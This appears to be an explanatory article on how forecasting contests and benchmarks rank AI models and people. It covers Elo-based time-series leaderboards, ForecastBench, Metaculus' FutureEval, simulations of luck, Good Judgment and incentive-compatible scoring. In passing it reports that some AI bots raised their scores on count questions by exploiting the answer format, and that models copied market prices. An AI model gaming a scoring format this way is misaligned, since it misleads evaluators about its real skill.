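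Models join at different times, so the developers rank them by *Elo rating*, a system from chess. A model wins a round against another if its average scaled error is lower, and only rounds that both entered count. A 400-point lead implies ten-to-one odds of winning a round.

The first published results, for 2025, come from a backtest rather than live submissions. The developers ran the models on past data to fill the platform, but entered each model only from its release date onward. This keeps outcomes out of the training data almost as well as a live test would, though the developers could see the data when they designed the contest. For example, they left out coal and gas generation because those series have long runs of zeros and sudden spikes that a model cannot predict from past values alone.

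Over more than 5,000 rounds, Chronos-2 had the highest rating (1289), followed by TiRex (1270) and Moirai-2.0 (1263). The best simple method, which repeats the last seasonal value, had a rating of 922. Based on these ratings, Chronos-2 would beat the simple method in about 89% of rounds but would beat TiRex in only about 53%.

The developers give each rating a 95% interval of roughly 90 points either way, so the leading models' intervals overlap. They calculate the interval by replaying the rounds in 500 random orders, which measures how much a rating depends on that order but not how much it would change in a different year. The interval hardly narrows as a model competes more, although the developers expect it to. Chronos-Bolt's interval after 5,090 rounds is as wide as Moirai-2.0's after 1,150.

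TiRex had a lower average error than Chronos-2 (0.68 against 0.73) but also a lower rating. The developers suggest that the larger models win more often but sometimes miss by more. The averages also cover different rounds, because TiRex came out in May and Chronos-2 in October. If late autumn was harder to forecast, Chronos-2 would have a higher average error even if it were the better model.

*LiveHouse-TS* covers more subjects, with 17 datasets in 11 domains, including weather, river flow, cryptocurrency prices and visits to Wikipedia. The time between data points ranges from one second to one year, and each dataset has its own forecast horizon. The published results are for June 2026 and cover only ten datasets because the other seven had gaps.

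One live benchmark scores a model only on outcomes that appear after the model joins. Its first ranking compares all models over the same fixed window, such as the past week. The second compares each pair of models on the tasks both have forecast, then averages each model's win rates across its opponents.

The pairwise ranking uses more data, but it can still favour a new model. Suppose an old model has competed all year and a new one only in December, and both face a third model that does badly in winter. The old model beats the third in 60% of rounds over the year and 75% of rounds in December, while the new model beats it in 70%. The new model gets the better win rate against the third, although the old model did better in December. Elo ratings have the same weakness. A fixed window avoids it but discards the older rounds.

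The table compares seven models' rankings on fixed test data with their rankings in live tests. The fixed-test columns give the share of comparisons a model won, so higher is better. The *LiveHouse-TS* columns give a model's average rank among 12 methods, so lower is better. CRPS, the continuous ranked probability score, is a proper score for a whole probability distribution.

| Model | Fixed test, point forecasts | LiveHouse-TS, squared error | Fixed test, probabilities | LiveHouse-TS, CRPS | TS-Arena, Elo |
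|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 87.2% | 3.80 | 91.4% | 7.25 | 1289 |
| TiRex | 77.0% | 4.00 | 83.3% | 7.05 | 1270 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 76.1% | 3.30 | 79.6% | 9.20 | 1240 |
| Toto-1.0 | 66.6% | 10.70 | 72.4% | 2.95 | not entered |
| TabPFN-TS | 63.9% | 5.80 | 69.7% | 4.70 | not entered |
| Moirai-2.0 | 62.4% | 4.70 | 67.4% | 2.30 | 1263 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 61.3% | 7.10 | 67.0% | 3.90 | 1214 |

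For point forecasts, the live rankings mostly agree with the fixed test. The rank correlation between the fixed test and *LiveHouse-TS* is 0.64, and Chronos-2 and TiRex lead both the fixed test and *TS-Arena*. Moirai-2.0 does better in live tests, but Shchur and colleagues probably lowered its place in the fixed test by replacing its scores on 28 tasks with those of Chronos-Bolt.

For probabilistic forecasts, the rank correlation is −0.71, so the order is largely reversed. *LiveHouse-TS* concludes that models which do well on fixed tests may not hold up in real use. But the reversal in June may not have lasted. In its weekly CRPS rankings for weeks 27 to 30 of the year, first place alternated among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS, three of which also lead the fixed tests.

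The combination of good point forecasts and poor CRPS shown by Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 may also have a technical cause. The platform converts every model's output to a common format, and treats a point forecast supplied without a probability range as having no uncertainty. If the platform received some models' forecasts without their usual probability ranges, those models would have poor CRPS even if their point forecasts were good.

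### ForecastBench: 1,000 questions every two weeks

Language models can also forecast events that have no data series, such as the passage of a law. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench to compare them with people. In the design Karger and colleagues describe, the institute releases 1,000 questions every other Sunday, and AI teams have 24 hours to answer. Half of the questions each combine two others in the set, asking for the probability that both events happen, that only one does, and so on.

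*Market questions* come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. *Dataset questions* come from a template. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Forecasters give eight probabilities for each dataset question, one each for 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead and 1, 3, 5 and 10 years ahead.

In 2024 the institute also put 200 of the questions to members of the public and to *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The best language models at the time did about as well as the median member of the public and significantly worse than the superforecasters' median.

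The institute has not collected superforecasts since, so the newest models and the superforecasters have no questions in common. It compares them using difficulty-adjusted Brier scores, which account for some questions being harder than others. Any such adjustment depends on forecasters who answered questions from both sets. Suppose superforecasters scored 0.08 in 2024 and an older model scored 0.12 on the same questions. Later, on a harder set, the older model scores 0.15 and a new model scores 0.11. The new model is 0.04 better than the older one, which was 0.04 worse than the superforecasters, so the new model and the superforecasters look equal.

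This assumes that the older model trailed the superforecasters by the same margin on the later questions. If its knowledge had become outdated and the superforecasters would have beaten it by 0.06 on those questions, they would have scored 0.09 and still been ahead of the new model. The comparison depends more on this assumption the longer the institute goes without new human forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters led every model in October 2025, with an adjusted score of 0.081. The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put their lead at 0.017, equal to about a year of AI progress. It projected that models would match them in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

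Parity likely came a little sooner, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 post *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, gathers recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. Tests found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and this system (p = 0.41) or systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16), but this does not show that they are equally accurate. The institute says its comparison with the superforecasters' 2024 forecasts grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

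The results on market questions have a further weakness, because the models receive the current market price. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment has an interest in the dispute because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found a similar problem. By 11 August 2026, 442 of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters had done worse than the price they were given, and none had done significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

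Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the market price. The objection therefore weakens the result for both sides, because if neither clearly beats the market, their similar scores are little evidence of who forecasts better without it. Dataset questions have no price to copy, and AI systems matched the superforecasters on those in May 2026. On the institute's preliminary leaderboard, which uses only dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in July. These questions suit AI, though, because forecasters can do well on them by looking up a lot of data and calculating how often similar changes have happened before.

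### FutureEval: bots against professionals on the same questions

Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives people and AI systems the same questions at the same time, so their scores don't need to be adjusted for question difficulty. Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes a $50,000 tournament for bots every four months, a smaller one every two weeks, and a leaderboard of AI models that all use the same prompt.

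The spring 2026 season ran from 7 January to 15 April. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), published in September, analyzes the season. The tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A new question opened every two hours and closed after 90 minutes. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus had picked for their records on the site, answered 99 of the same questions.

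The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts and answered in the last 90 minutes before the question closed. Answering late gave the bots a small advantage on fast-moving questions if a professional had forecast early and not updated the forecast.

Metaculus compared the combined forecast of the ten professionals with that of ten bots, which it chose by their scores on questions the professionals did not answer. This is fairer than choosing the best ten after seeing the results on the shared questions. The M6 organisers selected the best forecasters in that way, after seeing the results, when they tested the value of good forecasts.

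For a yes/no question, the score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professional team's probability),

using the probabilities that the teams gave to the outcome that occurred. If the professionals give an event 75%, the bots give it 60% and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75) = −22. If it does not happen, they score 100 × ln(0.40/0.25) = +47.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
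|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% less. The intervals for the last two rows do not overlap, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck. The interval also became much narrower, although the number of questions hardly changed (93 and 99). This suggests the two teams' forecasts had become more alike on individual questions as well as on average.

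The professionals' lead over the bots in spring 2026 was not statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.247). They scored higher on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Individually, though, nine of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot.

The summer season was closer still. Wilson (2026) reported on 1 December, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that the bot team scored −0.26 (p = 0.935). The change since spring was not statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the team of the ten best. Averaging all entrants' forecasts worked well in M6 and in the epidemic hubs, but here many weak bots pulled the combined forecast away from those of the good bots.

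Bots have also done well in a contest open to people. In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems, but the leaderboard is public.

Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their scores rather than the average because not every bot answers every question. A bot called futuresearch came 41st in spring because it answered only 51 questions, although its average would have put it in the top five. Ranking by the sum prevents a bot from winning through a few lucky answers, but it also penalizes a strong bot that joins late.

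The format can also give bots an advantage unrelated to forecasting skill. On questions about counts, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver, some bots raised their scores by putting all their probability on whole numbers, which people could not easily do by clicking on a screen. Metaculus now changes such questions to a format that does not reward this.

The tournament also worked as a controlled experiment, because Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own with the same prompt and different models. In eight pairs that differed only in how much the model reasoned, the version that reasoned more did better every time. If the pairs were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 250 tries, but they answered the same questions, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

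### Questions that resolve too late or too early

ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, so some of its 2024 questions will resolve in 2034. By December 2026, the 2024 dataset questions had reached only the first five of their eight horizons, up to one year. Newer models have long since replaced the ones that answered those questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of 2024, had an adjusted score of 0.117. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute measured 0.102 for a preview of Grok 4.20.

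Long-horizon results will therefore always describe obsolete models. They may still show whether AI's skill declines faster than people's as the horizon grows, which would help in judging newer models. But users have no direct evidence of how well today's best system forecasts five years ahead.

The Forecasting Research Institute waits about 50 days before it ranks a new model, when only the 7-day and 30-day dataset questions from the model's first round have resolved. The preliminary leaderboard appears after about ten days, when only the 7-day questions have resolved. The institute's researchers say their analysis shows that early rankings are fairly stable, but it cannot cover the three-year horizon because no question that long has resolved yet. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the resolved questions lean towards short horizons and dataset questions.

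Market questions can stay open for years, and Karger and colleagues score the open ones against the latest market price. This gives every model a score immediately, but it penalises disagreement with the market even when the model is right. If the market gives an event a 30% chance and a model gives it 60%, the model's squared error is 0.09 while the question is open, and a model that copied the market price has an error of 0. If the event then happens, the first model's error is 0.16 and the second's is 0.49.

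Waiting for the true outcome creates a different bias, because a question such as "Will this happen before 2031?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes. Suppose there are 100 such questions, each with a true probability of 20%, and five of the events happen in the first year. On those five, a forecaster who correctly gave 20% to every question has an average Brier score of 0.64, while one who gave 60% scores 0.16 and seems far better. When all 100 questions have resolved, with 20 events, the first forecaster scores 0.16 and the second 0.32.

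Organisers can avoid this bias by scoring questions only when their original deadline passes, even if the answer arrives earlier. FutureEval comes close, since its spring questions all resolved between January and May, but this means the tournament tests forecasts only a few months ahead. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that the open problem is how far AI's success carries over to less traditional questions, such as how one party's election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. These questions are harder to score live because only one party wins and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

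## How often the best forecaster wins: models and simulations

Modellers set the true probabilities and each entrant's accuracy, then simulate the contest thousands of times to see how often the best entrant wins. Game theorists have also studied how entrants behave when only first place earns a prize, a rule that gives them a reason to misreport their beliefs.

### Error and luck in a single score

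For an event with a true probability of p, a forecast of q has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The actual score also includes luck, which depends on the outcome X (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not):

(X − q)² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)² + (1 − 2q)(X − p).

The first part is the randomness of the event, which is the same for every forecaster. Even a perfect forecaster scores 0.25 on a coin flip. The second part is the squared error of the stated probability. The third part is luck, which averages zero because X equals p on average.

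Over N questions, the expected total is therefore

Σ p(1 − p) + N × σ²,

where σ is the forecaster's typical error, the root mean square gap between the stated and the true probabilities. Only the second term depends on the forecaster, so a more accurate forecaster always has a better expected score.

The differences in expected score are small. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) uses 100 questions, ten at each of the true probabilities 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. A perfect forecaster has an expected score of 16.75, and one whose probabilities are off by ten percentage points has an expected score of 17.75, which is 6% worse.

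### A perfect forecaster against a good one

MacKay compares the effect of luck with the effect of error. Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster always says 50% and scores exactly 0.25 on every question. A rival whose probabilities are off by 0.1 says 60% or 40%, and scores 0.16 after leaning the right way and 0.36 after leaning the wrong way. The rival's average score is 0.26, which is 0.01 worse than the perfect forecaster's. But the standard deviation of the rival's score on one question is 0.1, ten times as large as that difference.

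Luck shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, while the expected cost per question stays the same:

| Questions | Cost of the error, per question | Standard deviation of the average score | Chance that the rival beats the perfect forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | about 50% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | about 16% |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.005 | about 2% |

Over 100 questions, the rival wins by leaning the right way at least 56 times, which is not especially rare for a coin flipper.

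Luck matters most when the true probabilities are near 50%. If they were all 10%, luck would matter only 0.6 times as much, and the rival would win a 100-question contest about 5% of the time.

MacKay also compares two imperfect forecasters. If their probabilities typically differ by 0.1, the standard deviation of the gap between their average scores over 100 questions is at most 0.01. A gap much smaller than 0.02 is therefore weak evidence that one is better. In the football contest that MacKay won by 0.002, the organisers could confidently rank the leading players only to within three to five places.

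### Three hundred entrants

Aldous's simulation has 300 entrants, whose typical errors are spread evenly from 0 (the best) to 0.3 (the worst). On each question, an entrant with an error of 0.1 gives a probability that is 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, at random. The errors are independent across questions and entrants, and Aldous truncates forecasts to between 0 and 1.

In simulated contests with 300 entrants, the more accurate of two entrants usually beats the other. An entrant with an error of 0.1 beats one with an error of 0.15 in 78% of contests, and one with an error of 0.2 in 92%. But the overall winner is most often around the 100th most accurate entrant, and the few most accurate never win.

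The most accurate entrants make almost the same forecasts and so get almost the same score. Less accurate entrants make many different forecasts. Most of them score worse, but in a large group a few will happen to err in the direction of the actual outcomes on most questions and so score better.

The arithmetic is easiest if all 100 events have a true probability of 50%. An entrant with an error of σ then has an expected score of 25 + 100σ² and a standard deviation of 10σ. This table compares entrants who are all equally lucky, by 2.5 standard deviations (lower scores are better):

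| Typical error | Expected score | Score with luck of 2.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.00 | 25.00 |
| 0.02 | 25.04 | 24.54 |
| 0.1 | 26.00 | 23.50 |
| 0.2 | 29.00 | 24.00 |
| 0.3 | 34.00 | 26.50 |

A perfect forecaster can't gain from luck, and one with an error of 0.02 can gain only half a point. An error of 0.3 is too large for even very good luck to offset. A forecaster with an error of 0.125 is the most likely to win. On Aldous's own mix of questions, luck matters about a fifth less, so the most likely winner has an error of about 0.1 and ranks 100th in skill among the 300 entrants.

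More questions help, but slowly. For a given amount of luck, the error level most likely to win is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so going from 100 questions to 400 would halve it.

The result also depends on how accurate the best entrants are. When Aldous raised the range of errors to 0.05–0.35, then to 0.1–0.4 and 0.15–0.45, the more accurate entrants soon became the most likely winners. Once even the best entrant has an error of 0.15, nobody is in the range where greater accuracy means less of the luck that helps an entrant win. But the winners and the top ten finishers were still less concentrated among the very best entrants than one might expect. Aldous concludes that winning is strong evidence of superior ability only if the better forecasters are not reliably close to the true probabilities.

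### What if entrants make the same mistakes?

The model has two unrealistic features: entrants' errors are independent, and no entrant leans consistently high or low. Aldous considers the first more serious. Real entrants see the same news and data, so on a given question most of them will probably be wrong in the same direction. If all 300 say 60% for an event with a true probability of 50%, that question doesn't separate them. Shared errors therefore leave fewer distinct sets of forecasts, and fewer chances for somebody to be lucky.

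Aldous tested a few other kinds of error. If every entrant overestimates probabilities, the most accurate one has a comparatively good chance of winning, because the others gain only when more events happen than expected. If half the entrants overestimate and half underestimate, the most accurate entrants tend to win when about as many events happen as expected, and some of the biased entrants win otherwise.

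Shared errors can also increase the effect of luck, because one unusual month can move a whole family of similar methods up or down the ranking together. Luck could therefore matter less or more in a real contest than in Aldous's model. Even so, an entrant in the model can be likely to beat any one rival without being likely to win.

### Good Judgment: do the best stay the best?

Aldous points out that picking the top performers from a tournament assumes that a good score mostly reflects ability. The best evidence on whether this is true of human forecasters comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, launched in 2011. Five university-based groups competed to make the most accurate forecasts of world events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, based at the University of Pennsylvania,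 won.

In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed 743 forecasters who had taken part in both of the competition's first two years and made at least 30 predictions. They made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions. Because forecasters chose which questions to answer, the researchers standardised scores within each question to compare each forecaster with others who answered it.

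Forecasters who did well on some questions tended to do well on others, which suggests that accuracy was not mostly luck. Cronbach's alpha, which is near 0 when results on different questions are unrelated and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.88. The researchers also picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when the average forecaster had attempted only 15. On the remaining questions, the two groups' scores differed by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, and the gap lasted for the full two years.

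This is strong evidence that forecasters differ in ability, but it compares only the best with the worst. Separating the top 100 from the bottom 100 of 743 forecasters is much easier than finding the best person among the top 100, and Aldous's paradox concerns the harder task. Part of the lasting difference also came from the project's experimental conditions. Some forecasters were randomly assigned to work in teams or receive training in probability, and many stayed in the same condition for both years. Working in a team had a correlation of 0.30 with accuracy, while the highest correlation for any intelligence test was 0.23.

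After its first year, the Good Judgment Project put the top 2% of its forecasters, whom it called *superforecasters*, into five teams. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If the ranking had been pure luck, only about 2% would have kept it. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's performance and the next was 0.65.

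A correlation of 0.65 means that forecasters who did extremely well in one year should on average lose about a third of their lead in the next, because part of it was luck. But *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the superforecasters did not fall back towards the average in either of the next two years. Working in elite teams probably made up for the expected decline. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* describes members of these teams as more likely than other forecasters to share news and question one another. Mellers and colleagues conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". Nobody tested how the same people would have done on their own, so their later success is weaker evidence about the original ranking than it looks.

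The scoring rule was also flawed. The project averaged each forecaster's Brier scores over the days that a question was open, and a question closed early if the event happened. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, show that this can reward exaggeration. Suppose a question runs for a year, and the event has a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks and no chance after that. Those two weeks determine the forecaster's whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by forecasting 74% during those weeks. Sempere and Lawsen think an advantage of 10–20% from exploiting the rule would not have changed the outcome, because the superforecasters were 35–72% more accurate than any rival group.

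*Crowd Prediction Systems* describes a process for finding the best forecasters that involved thousands of people and hundreds of questions over several years, and warns that studies with fewer questions may identify top performers less reliably. In *Human judgement forecasting tournaments*, a study of English public health practitioners during the COVID-19 pandemic, nine people took part in two small tournaments, and their results in the two were barely correlated. Nine people are too few to show that ability did not matter, but the organisers could not have used the first tournament to pick forecasters for the second.

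Good Judgment's results can be reconciled with Aldous's simulation. The project selected a group of forecasters rather than a single winner, and probably few of its forecasters came close to the true probabilities of wars and resignations. In Aldous's model, accurate forecasters have a clear advantage under those conditions.

### Why a prize for first place rewards exaggeration

In the models so far, entrants report what they believe. A proper score encourages this if their reward rises in proportion to the score, but in a contest with one prize, an entrant's expected reward depends only on the chance of finishing first.

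*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event and two entrants. Ann believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and Ben believes 90% and reports it. If Ann reports 80%, she scores better than Ben only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95%, she scores better whenever it happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Reporting 95% worsens her expected squared error from 0.16 to 0.18, but by her own estimate it makes her four times as likely to win.

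With three entrants, an honest forecaster can have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes an event with a true probability of 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Alice is by far the best forecaster, but she can't win, because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it doesn't. She would win half the time if she said 0% or 100%.

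Some contestants consider their rivals' forecasts when choosing their own. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 Kaggle contest to forecast the US college basketball tournament. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his rivals' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the highest chance of finishing in the top five.

With many entrants, the incentive to exaggerate forecasts becomes extreme. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies contests in which all entrants have the same beliefs and care only about winning. In an *equilibrium*, no entrant can improve their chance of winning by changing only their own forecasts. If there are enough entrants, every entrant in equilibrium gives every event a probability of either 0 or 100%.

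Suppose 1,000 entrants all know that an event has a 70% chance of happening. In equilibrium, about 700 of them say 100% and about 300 say 0%. The entrants who predicted the actual outcome tie for first place and the organisers draw the winner at random, so each of the 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. Anyone who honestly says 70% has no chance, because somebody else will always have a perfect score. The forecasts still average 70%, so the organisers could recover the right probability, but the ranking would not show who knew it.

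Real entrants hold different beliefs, and many aren't trying to win, like the M6 teams that submitted the benchmark's forecasts. The result therefore describes the incentives in a large field better than it predicts what entrants will do.

### When the favourite hedges

Adding more questions to a competition does not always remove the incentive to misreport, as Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. Many researchers have assumed that enough questions would remove it, and Aldous writes that it is best to be honest in the long run. In the paper's example, one expert knows the true probability of every event, while the rivals know nothing and always say 50%. The expert does better by *hedging*, which means moving the forecasts towards those of the rivals.

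Suppose there are ten events, each with a 90% chance of going the way the expert expects. If the expert says 90%, he beats the rivals outright when at least eight events go the expected way, which has a probability of 93%. If he says 70%, seven are enough, and the probability rises to 99%. His expected squared error is worse, at 0.13 per question instead of 0.09, but a leader with a large advantage can accept that in return for a lower risk of losing.

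Monroe and colleagues prove that an expert in this position has a reason to hedge with any number of events, but the gain quickly becomes negligible as the number grows. With 100 events, an honest expert would lose only if 30 or more went the unexpected way, which almost never happens. Hedging by a clear favourite therefore does little harm to the ranking, but it makes the forecasts worse, since the organisers receive 70% from an expert who knows the probability is 90%.

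Monroe and colleagues also find a case in which two entrants stay roughly honest. Each must think they have a chance of winning and be unsure enough about the outcomes and the other's forecasts. Monroe and colleagues expect these conditions to hold when the number of events is moderate, as in geopolitical tournaments. With a very large number, the better forecaster builds a lead that leaves the other no chance of winning.

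Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster in a contest with 30 other players and five questions, in which the top three won prizes. When honest, this forecaster won a prize 13.5% of the time, compared with about 10% for a player with average luck and ability. Distorting the forecasts on one or two questions raised the perfect forecaster's chance to between 16% and 17%. The incentive to distort a single forecast was much weaker once a contest had about ten questions. Luck was a bigger problem than dishonesty in this simulation, because even perfect knowledge raised the chance of a prize by less than four percentage points.

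### A lottery that makes honesty pay

Organisers could avoid the problem by paying every entrant in proportion to a proper score. Witkowski and colleagues note that a single large prize attracts more publicity and is cheaper to administer, and they look for a way to award one without penalising entrants who report their true beliefs.

They first prove that no rule without randomness can always make honesty strictly the best choice. Such a rule has only finitely many possible results, since each entrant either wins or does not, while an entrant can choose from infinitely many probabilities. Some different reports must therefore lead to the same results.

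Their solution is a lottery in which accurate forecasters have better odds. For a single event with n entrants, entrant i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − average R of the other entrants),

where R is 1 minus the squared error. Everyone starts with an equal chance, and the organisers raise or lower it according to how the entrant's score compares with the others'. The entrant's own forecast affects only Rᵢ, which is a proper score, so the best way to increase the chance of winning is to report honestly.

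When Ann reports her true forecast in her contest with Ben, the lottery gives her a 48.5% chance of winning if the event happens and a 58.5% chance if it does not. By her own beliefs, her overall chance is 50.5%. Reporting 95% instead would lower it to 49.4%, so honesty is slightly better, whereas under the usual rule exaggerating made her four times as likely to win.

These numbers also show the cost. Suppose Ann is right that the true chance is 80%. The lottery then picks her, the better forecaster, only 50.5% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that for one event and two entrants no other honest rule can do better, under mild technical conditions. (The usual rule would do worse here if both entrants were honest, because Ann would win only 20% of the time.)

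With n entrants, a single lottery gives even a perfect forecaster at most a 2/n chance of winning. With 300 entrants, that is 0.67%, against 0.33% for an entrant with average scores. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a separate lottery for each question, with the prize going to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the chance of picking the best forecaster approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. Entrants still do best by forecasting honestly, as long as they don't think that one event tells them anything about another.

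Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues calculate that the number of questions the lotteries need to pick a good forecaster grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of entrants, compared with log n for choosing the top score among honest entrants. By their formulas, about 1,500 questions are enough for the top-score rule to pick from 100 entrants, with 95% probability, somebody whose expected score per question is within 0.1 of the best. For the lotteries, the figure is about 440,000. These are worst-case guarantees, so a typical contest would need fewer. But a gap of 0.1 is very large, since all 300 of Aldous's entrants are within 0.1 of a perfect forecaster.

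The difficulty is clearest in an extreme case where one of 300 entrants is certain and right on all 100 questions, and the other 299 are certain and wrong on all of them. The perfect entrant has a 1 in 150 chance of winning each lottery, and so a 51% chance of winning none of the 100. The usual rule would always pick this entrant.

Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues propose a compromise that accepts slightly dishonest forecasts. They adapt a method from machine learning that makes each entrant's chance of winning change smoothly with the total score, so a small change in one forecast can't turn a loser into a winner. Any report too far from the entrant's true belief then always lowers the chance of winning. The number of questions needed grows only with log n, as under the top-score rule.

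### Which contests are most exposed

Luck and bad incentives distort results most in contests with few independent outcomes, even if those contests collect many forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every event is a copy of the first, so no rule can identify the best forecaster, however many events there are. M5 had 42,840 series, but they all covered the same 28 days. Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest asked for 2,278 probabilities, one for every possible pairing of 68 teams, but a knockout tournament with 68 teams has only 67 games.

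Luck has more effect on who wins in larger fields, but the effect grows slowly. The luckiest of 10 equally good entrants typically scores about 1.5 standard deviations better than average, the luckiest of 300 about 2.9, and the luckiest of 5,000 about 3.7. An organiser who wants the ranking to reflect ability therefore gains more from adding rounds than from limiting the number of entrants.

Allowing several entries per team gives a team more chances to win by luck. The AI Weather Quest ranks each team by the best of its three models. If all models were equally good and their luck independent, a team with three would be three times as likely to finish first as a team with one. Models from the same team usually resemble one another, so the advantage is smaller unless the team makes them different on purpose. Landgraf's contest allowed two entries, which let a team bet on both sides of an uncertain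 game. Organisers can remove most of this advantage by making each team name its main entry before the first round.

On open websites, one person can also create several accounts. Sempere and Lawsen point out that if a site scores forecasters relative to the crowd, someone could make bad forecasts from extra accounts so that their main account looks better.

Entrants who can see the standings can judge when to gamble and when to play safe. MacKay was leading the 2010 football contest with a few games to go, and the player in second place had been submitting bookmakers' odds. MacKay switched to more cautious forecasts, almost identical to those odds, so that the rival could hardly catch up. Players further behind have an incentive to take more risk, as Staněk showed for the investors in M6.

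MacKay's remedy is to make everyone submit all their forecasts in advance. This can't work in a real-time competition, where the point is to forecast from the latest information. Organisers could instead hide the standings until the last round, but entrants would then lose the feedback that helps them improve and, in a year-long contest, a reason to keep going.

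## Testing a difference in scores: how many rounds are enough

In a real contest, a statistician must judge from the scores alone whether the gap between two methods is larger than luck would usually produce. The standard tool is a test that the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

The test starts from the difference between the two methods' scores in each round. Working with differences removes much of the luck, because a freak fortnight that hurts both methods mostly cancels out. The test statistic is

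DM = average difference ÷ standard error of the average difference.

If the rounds are independent, the standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n, where n is the number of rounds. For two equally good methods, the average difference divided by its standard error would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time, so statisticians call such a value significant at the 5% level. According to the review *Forecasting* (2020), the test needs few assumptions and works for many kinds of score. The main condition is that the average, variance and correlations of the differences stay the same over time. Entrants can violate this condition by changing their methods halfway through a contest.

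Suppose that one method scores 0.05 better than another on average, that the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 from round to round, and that the contest has 26 rounds, as the Rodeo did. The standard error is 0.3/√26, or about 0.06, so the lead is less than one standard error and proves nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the contest would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3/0.05)² ≈ 280 independent rounds,

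where 0.84 is the extra margin that gives 80% power. At one round a fortnight, that takes about 11 years. Halving the difference would quadruple the number of rounds.

With only 26 rounds, the better method has about a one-in-seven chance of showing a statistically significant lead. To be significant, its observed lead would have to exceed about 0.115, more than twice the true value. A significant result from a short contest therefore tends to exaggerate the winner's advantage.

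Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, simulated pairs of error series for two equally accurate methods and recorded how much their mean squared errors differed by chance. The table shows the ratio that only 5% of the pairs exceeded. A ratio of 1.20 means that one method's mean squared error is 20% higher than the other's.

| Correlation between the two methods' errors | Correlation between one period and the next | 20 periods | 40 periods | 80 periods | 160 periods |
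|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.16 | 1.70 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
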